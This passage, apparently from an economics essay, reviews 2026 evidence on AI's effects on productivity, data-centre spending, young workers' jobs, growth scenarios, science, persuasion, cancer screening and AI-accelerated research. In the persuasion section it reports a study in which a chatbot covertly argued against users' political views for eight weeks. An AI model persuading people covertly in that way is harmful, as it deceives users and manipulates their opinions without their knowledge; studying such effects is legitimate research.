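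The longer record is more useful. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. After nearly seven years, output per hour is about 5.4% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The 0.8% from the estimate above would account for roughly a seventh of that. The 2.3% rate is also only slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947.

Much of the improvement in U.S. productivity came too early for AI to explain it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that the pickup mostly reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City compared industries and found that those that had adopted more AI grew faster. But a handful of industries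 produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change.

Some economists see more evidence of AI's effect in the recent numbers. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no trace of AI in the national figures, but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, believes that a small gain from AI is beginning to show "if you squint". Shallow adoption would also produce a small gain, so these views differ less than they seem to.

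### The data-centre boom

AI's largest visible effect on the economy so far is spending on the buildings and computers that run it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts this spending at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year, a larger share than telecommunications companies spent on their networks in the late 1990s. It was still growing quickly in the third quarter, when investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% while investment in housing fell (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter to 4.3%, partly because of the AI buildout (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

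Yet Furman finds that the buildout has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that American companies imported three-quarters of what they bought. Imports don't count towards GDP, so only the remaining quarter of the extra spending added to it. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows the same pattern in the quarterly accounts, where AI-related imports subtract about as much from growth as AI-related investment adds.

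Furman's figure doubles to 0.6% when it includes the effect of higher share prices, which have made people richer and more willing to spend. He got these results from one model, the Federal Reserve's, and left out productivity gains. Other estimates are much higher. According to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), AI could be driving about a third of the country's growth. If the economy grew by about 2% a year from mid-2024, when the extra spending began, Furman's 0.6% would be only about an eighth of the growth since then. The two figures may cover different periods, but any estimate that counts the computers without subtracting the imported ones will be far too high.

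The boom has also drawn resources from elsewhere. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% in a year. Higher interest rates are part of the reason, because extra demand pushes rates up when an economy has little spare capacity.

This spending does not fit either account neatly, because companies are building for expected customers and for models that do not exist yet. The effect on the economy has come before the capability meant to justify it. The boom shows that AI can change an economy a good deal through expectations alone. If those expectations prove wrong and the gains in share prices disappear, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower for a year.

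### Jobs for young workers

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of employers with between 3.5 and 5 million workers, and grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it was largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Total employment at these firms still grew by about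 6%.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation needs, it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and some of the differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think AI is not the most plausible explanation. Other critics pointed to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied in February that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. The gap has also kept growing since interest rates peaked.

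*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for the effect in a national survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That would be a loss for the graduate, but a much smaller one for the economy than mass unemployment.

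The gap reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, growing by just under half a percentage point a month. In the next 11 months it grew by another four points, or slightly over a third of a point a month. It did not widen any faster in that second period, even though frontier models were improving faster and AI agents had become far more capable. We would expect this if employers were slowly adjusting to tools they already had, or if AI was not the main cause.

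### Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity

Economists can also ask whether the whole economy is heading towards explosive growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined explosive growth as more than 20% a year and proposed seven signs to look for in ordinary statistics.

He starts from the fact that rapid progress in computing does not by itself make an economy grow rapidly, because people also need food, buildings and energy. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its productivity growth multiplied by its share of spending. If information technology improves by 50% a year and makes up 2% of spending, it adds one percentage point to growth. To add 20 points, it would have to make up 40% of spending. That can happen only if people and firms readily replace other things with information as it gets cheaper. Otherwise those other things become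 weak links that hold growth back.

In 2015, five of the seven signs were absent. Data from 2026 update most of them:

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus's result in 2015 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to the fastest-improving industries | No | No comparable update |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Faster than in 2007–2019, but close to the average since 1947 |
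| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, reaching the critical level around 2100 | Yes: labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | No: memory chips and rented AI chips became more expensive |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | Unclear: business investment is its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Probably, given the data-centre boom |
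| Wages grow faster | No | No: real hourly pay rose 0.7% in a year |

The two signs present in 2015 are still the clearest. In Nordhaus's model, growth begins to accelerate noticeably once capital receives more than 80% of income. Capital's share is now 47.3%, if it includes all income that does not go to workers. At the rate Nordhaus projected, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his original date. To reach 80% by 2036, it would have to rise by more than three points a year.

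The fourth sign in the table may need to be reversed. The price of computing normally falls about 30% a year, but in the spring of 2026 Todd found that the cost of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months. Nordhaus would count this as evidence against an approaching singularity, but Todd considers it a possible sign of one, because a chip that can run several AI workers is worth more when those workers get better. If algorithms improve faster than factories can supply chips, the price should rise towards the value of the work the chips can do.

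Together, the tests would also detect explosive growth only once AI had spread through the economy. American business output grew by 2.6% over the last year, which is good evidence that no economic singularity is happening, but very little evidence of how fast research is moving at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates how much AI could change the economy by 2030. Its scenarios vary how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one, and 32% higher in the extreme one.

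In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office, professional and managerial work by 2030. The economy then grows by 15% a year, still below Nordhaus's 20%, and nearly one in five workers in those occupations is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages for everyone else, such as electricians and builders, are 34% higher because their work becomes the scarce part of production.

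Korinek and his colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked almost 11,000 American adults what they expected, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the small effects in today's statistics are consistent with all of them.

In the model by Korinek and his colleagues, nearly all the extra growth comes from wide use of AI. AI also speeds up research, but this raises output per worker by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because physical tasks slow research down and new ideas take years to accumulate. They think this is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

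Another reason not to read it as a point against self-improvement is that the model uses AI's abilities in 2030 as an input. AI would have to improve very quickly to do half of all office work within four years, and AI-accelerated research may be the only way to get there. The growth would still come from ordinary use, but it might not be possible without the faster research.

### Science, persuasion and cancer screening

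Scientists have taken up AI faster than most people. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk.

Saving scientists time can lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten good ideas a month and could test eight, so its backlog grew by two a month. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15 but the number of tests only to nine, the laboratory makes faster progress, but its backlog grows by six a month. A cleverer model that produced 30 ideas would help only if it chose better ones or made the tests quicker. The figures for hours saved are the scientists' own estimates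 and may be exaggerated, but people have less reason to misjudge whether a list of experiments is getting longer.

AI's effect on people's opinions depends even more on how they encounter it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. That ability may well have come from a better model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more worrying use of it. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

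Chatbots can persuade people, but somebody has to get people into the conversation. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation and the effect lasted, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. If half of all voters regularly discussed politics with a chatbot that argued a case, it could move by ten points. A change in people's habits alone could produce that shift, using the models of 2026.

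Breast-cancer screening shows that a useful AI system can be slow to reach patients, for reasons that have little to do with how advanced the best AI models are. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could have been chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut scan-reading work by 44%.

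The researchers had to wait until the women's next screening was due to count the cancers found between screenings, so the software was years old when they published. It was a specialised tool for reading scans, not a general model. Hospitals elsewhere could adopt it now and find about seven more of every hundred cancers, even if AI research goes no faster.

### Where new models made a quick difference

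Some changes did follow closely after better models, and the largest was the growth in AI companies' revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

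In an earlier essay Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in the first three months of the year, an annual growth rate of 81-fold. Anthropic had just released models that were clearly better at working alone. They could do an hour's programming for about $0.30, when a person would have cost about $30. Sales can evidently grow within weeks, rather than decades, when a model becomes good enough to take over a job that a business already pays for and the business can check the result.

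Todd points out that revenue is hard to fake, but it does not measure how much the economy has changed. On Furman's figures, $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad. Some may also have replaced other spending, for example on outside programmers.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote Bun, a tool for running web programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

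Models from 2024 could not have done this, so these projects are strong evidence that advances in frontier models matter. They are also unusually favourable cases, because when engineers rewrite a program, the old version defines exactly what the new one should do, and they can automatically test one against the other. They don't have to find out what customers want, the part of programming that Narayanan expects to grow.

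The clearest jumps in capability came in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems no fast method can even slightly improve on the standard approximations. That month, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* described this proof and a second one from OpenAI, which showed that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. In November, OpenAI's models settled what Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results came directly from new models at a leading company and did not depend on AI being widely used.

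The economic effects of these proofs will probably be small for some time. The Unique Games proof mostly rules out improvements that engineers might otherwise look for. One of the November results is a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, with a better guarantee of how many steps it will need. Airlines and factories use linear programming to plan their operations, but businesses already solve enormous problems of this kind every day with older methods that work well in practice. The proofs matter more as evidence of what the same models might do in other fields where a computer can check the answer.

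### Faster research, more chips or wider use

AI-accelerated research can't have contributed much to the earlier changes. The data-centre boom began in mid-2024, and the gap in young people's employment had reached 15% by July 2025. Companies had relied on human researchers and a rapidly growing supply of chips to build nearly all the models in use by then. Self-improvement can be an important cause only of changes since about the end of 2025, such as the surge in revenue, the large rewrites and the new proofs.

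Even in AI research, AI accounts for only some of the progress. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI had made researchers at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, and that this made overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. On that estimate, AI was responsible for one-sixth of the progress (0.2 ÷ 1.2). He thought an unusually large training run explained Mythos Preview better than AI's help with research did. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was probably about five times as large.

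METR's autumn assessment implies a bigger role. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, then AI is responsible for 0.8 of every two units of progress, or 40%. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues gave allow a rough division of the rest. At the old pace, cheaper chips and higher spending multiplied effective compute by about 3.75 a year and better algorithms by about 3, so computing power supplied slightly more than half of the growth. If the same was true at Anthropic, a year's progress at the doubled pace divides like this:

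| Source of progress | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Research that AI made faster | 40% |
| More and cheaper computing power | 27% |
| Research at the pace people had managed before | 23% |
| Other causes of the speed-up, such as hiring | 10% |

These shares are only as reliable as METR's guess of 80%, and they cover only well-specified tasks at one company. No outside group has made a similar assessment at OpenAI, where the proofs came from. The shares also can't really be added together, because researchers and chips depend on each other.

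In economic data, the effects of new abilities are even harder to separate from the effects of cheaper, wider use. A new model usually does more than the last one and also makes older abilities cheaper, so a firm that starts using AI after a release may be responding to either change. The same data centres run experiments, train new models and serve customers, and the companies publish little about how they split the capacity. New models also lead to wider use, and the revenue from that use helps pay for the next models.

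A fair test would give some firms each new model as it came out, keep similar firms on a good model from 2025, and compare their output after two or three years. If the second group did nearly as well, most of the gains would have come from learning to use existing models. Few firms would volunteer to stay on an older model while their competitors used better ones.
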